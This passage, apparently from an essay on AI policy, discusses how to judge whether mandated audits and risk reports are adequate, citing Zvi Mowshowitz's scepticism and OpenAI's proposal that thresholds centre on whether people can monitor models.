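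The larger difficulty is deciding when a safeguard is adequate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory audits and risk reports but doubts they will do much to constrain a company determined to satisfy them on paper. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. OpenAI suggests that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. That is a sensible place to start, because a developer that can't see its models' failures could complete every required cycle and still learn nothing about the most dangerous ones.
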